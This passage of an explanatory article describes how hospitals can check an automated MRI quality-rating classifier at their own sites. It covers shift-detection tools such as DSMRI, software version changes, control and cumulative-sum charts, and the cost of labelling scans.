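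The simplest test flags any metric outside its usual range in the training data, but it gives many false alarms. If the limits for each of 64 independent metrics exclude the most extreme 1% of training scans at each end, about 73% of ordinary scans (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) would have at least one metric outside its limits. Real metrics are correlated, so the figure would be lower, but still too high to be useful. A better test counts the out-of-range metrics in each scan and compares that with the usual count in training, or compares the medians of a whole batch with the training medians.

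DSMRI, the tool from Kushol and colleagues, compares groups of scans using 22 features. These include familiar quality metrics and measures of texture and of fine and coarse detail. The tool draws a map that places similar scans close together, measures the distance between groups, and tests how accurately a classifier can tell the groups apart. If a hospital's scans form a separate cluster from the training scans, the rater is working on images unlike those it was trained on.

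The choice of features can affect how well a tool handles scans from different scanners. Kushol and colleagues also tried MRQy, an earlier quality-control tool, and found that its features did not cluster scans accurately in large collections with varied scanners. Some of those features, such as voxel size, come from the file header and become identical for every site once software resamples the images to a common grid.

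A change in the quality software can also produce a separate cluster. MRIQC 23.1.0, released in June 2023, replaced the program that divides the brain into tissues and changed how the software finds the outline of the head. Its metrics may therefore differ from those the old classifier was trained on, even for the same scan. Before attributing the cluster to the scanner, a hospital should compute the metrics for its own scans and the training scans with the same version.

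Like any shift alarm, these tools can detect that a hospital's scans are different, but not whether the ratings are wrong, and they can miss a serious fault. An open issue in the MRIQC-learn index is a report that the classifier can't recognise scans with part of the brain missing. A hospital that knows of such faults among its own scans should include several examples in its test and report those results separately from the random sample.

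### Repeat the check after an upgrade

A local test result applies only to the scanner, protocol and software version tested. After a planned change to any of these, the hospital can label the next 150 or so scans. If about 13% of them are bad, that is enough to reveal a severe loss of sensitivity. The hospital also needs to recalculate any stored median and range used for site-wise normalisation.

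When the quality software changes, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored scans and count the verdicts that differ. It needs new labels only if many verdicts change. Hagen and colleagues advise using one version for a whole study, and MRIQC records its version in every report.

Control charts can help detect unannounced changes. They were developed to monitor factory production, and radiology departments use them to follow routine scanner tests. The simplest version plots a value over time and flags any point more than three standard deviations from the usual level. If a rater normally rejects 12% of a site's 200 scans a month, the standard deviation is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 2.3 percentage points, so the alarm limits are about 5% and 19%.

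Such a chart is slow to detect modest changes. If an update increased the usual rejection rate to 16%, the chart would raise an alarm in only about one month in eight. A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small excesses. Each month, the hospital takes the rejection rate, subtracts the usual 12% and an allowance of half a standard deviation (1.15 points), and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes four standard deviations, or 9.2 points. At a rate of 16%, the total grows by about 2.85 points a month and passes the limit in the fourth month.

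An alarm doesn't show whether the patients or the scanner caused the change, but repeated scans of one healthy volunteer can help to separate the two. Provins and Esteban's project scanned the same person in 40 sessions. The project did not use the scans to monitor upgrades, but a lasting jump in the metrics from such a volunteer's scans would point to the scanner, provided the person lay equally still. A rater can also become less reliable while its rejection rate stays steady, if it starts missing bad scans and rejecting good ones in equal numbers.

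### Does labelling at every site defeat the purpose?

An automated rater that needs hundreds of expert labels at each site is not worth using in a small study, because it doesn't spare people from looking at scans. A study with 300 scans has fewer than the 475 needed to measure sensitivity, and people can inspect all 300 in 5 to 25 hours.

For a hospital with 10,000 scans, inspecting them all would take 167 to 833 hours. Labelling 475 scans and then reviewing the fifth of the rest that the rater ranks worst would take about a quarter of that time. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how many bad scans would escape review, which the hospital can't estimate without the labels. If 13% of scans are bad, about a quarter of the bad ones would escape at an AUC of 0.90, and nearly 60% would at 0.70.

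Checking a rater is hardest in collections with many small sites. The CATI training and test sets together had 6,848 scans from 60 sites, an average of about 114 per site, which is too few to measure the rater's sensitivity precisely at each one. Researchers using such a collection could label a few dozen scans at each site to find the worst failures, and pool sites that share a scanner model and protocol to get more precise estimates. Pooling can hide an unusual fault at a single site.

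The labelling is also useful even without the rater. Hagen and colleagues recommend looking at scans as soon as they are acquired, because a person may notice a fault that affects every image, and the site can then fix the scanner before collecting hundreds more.
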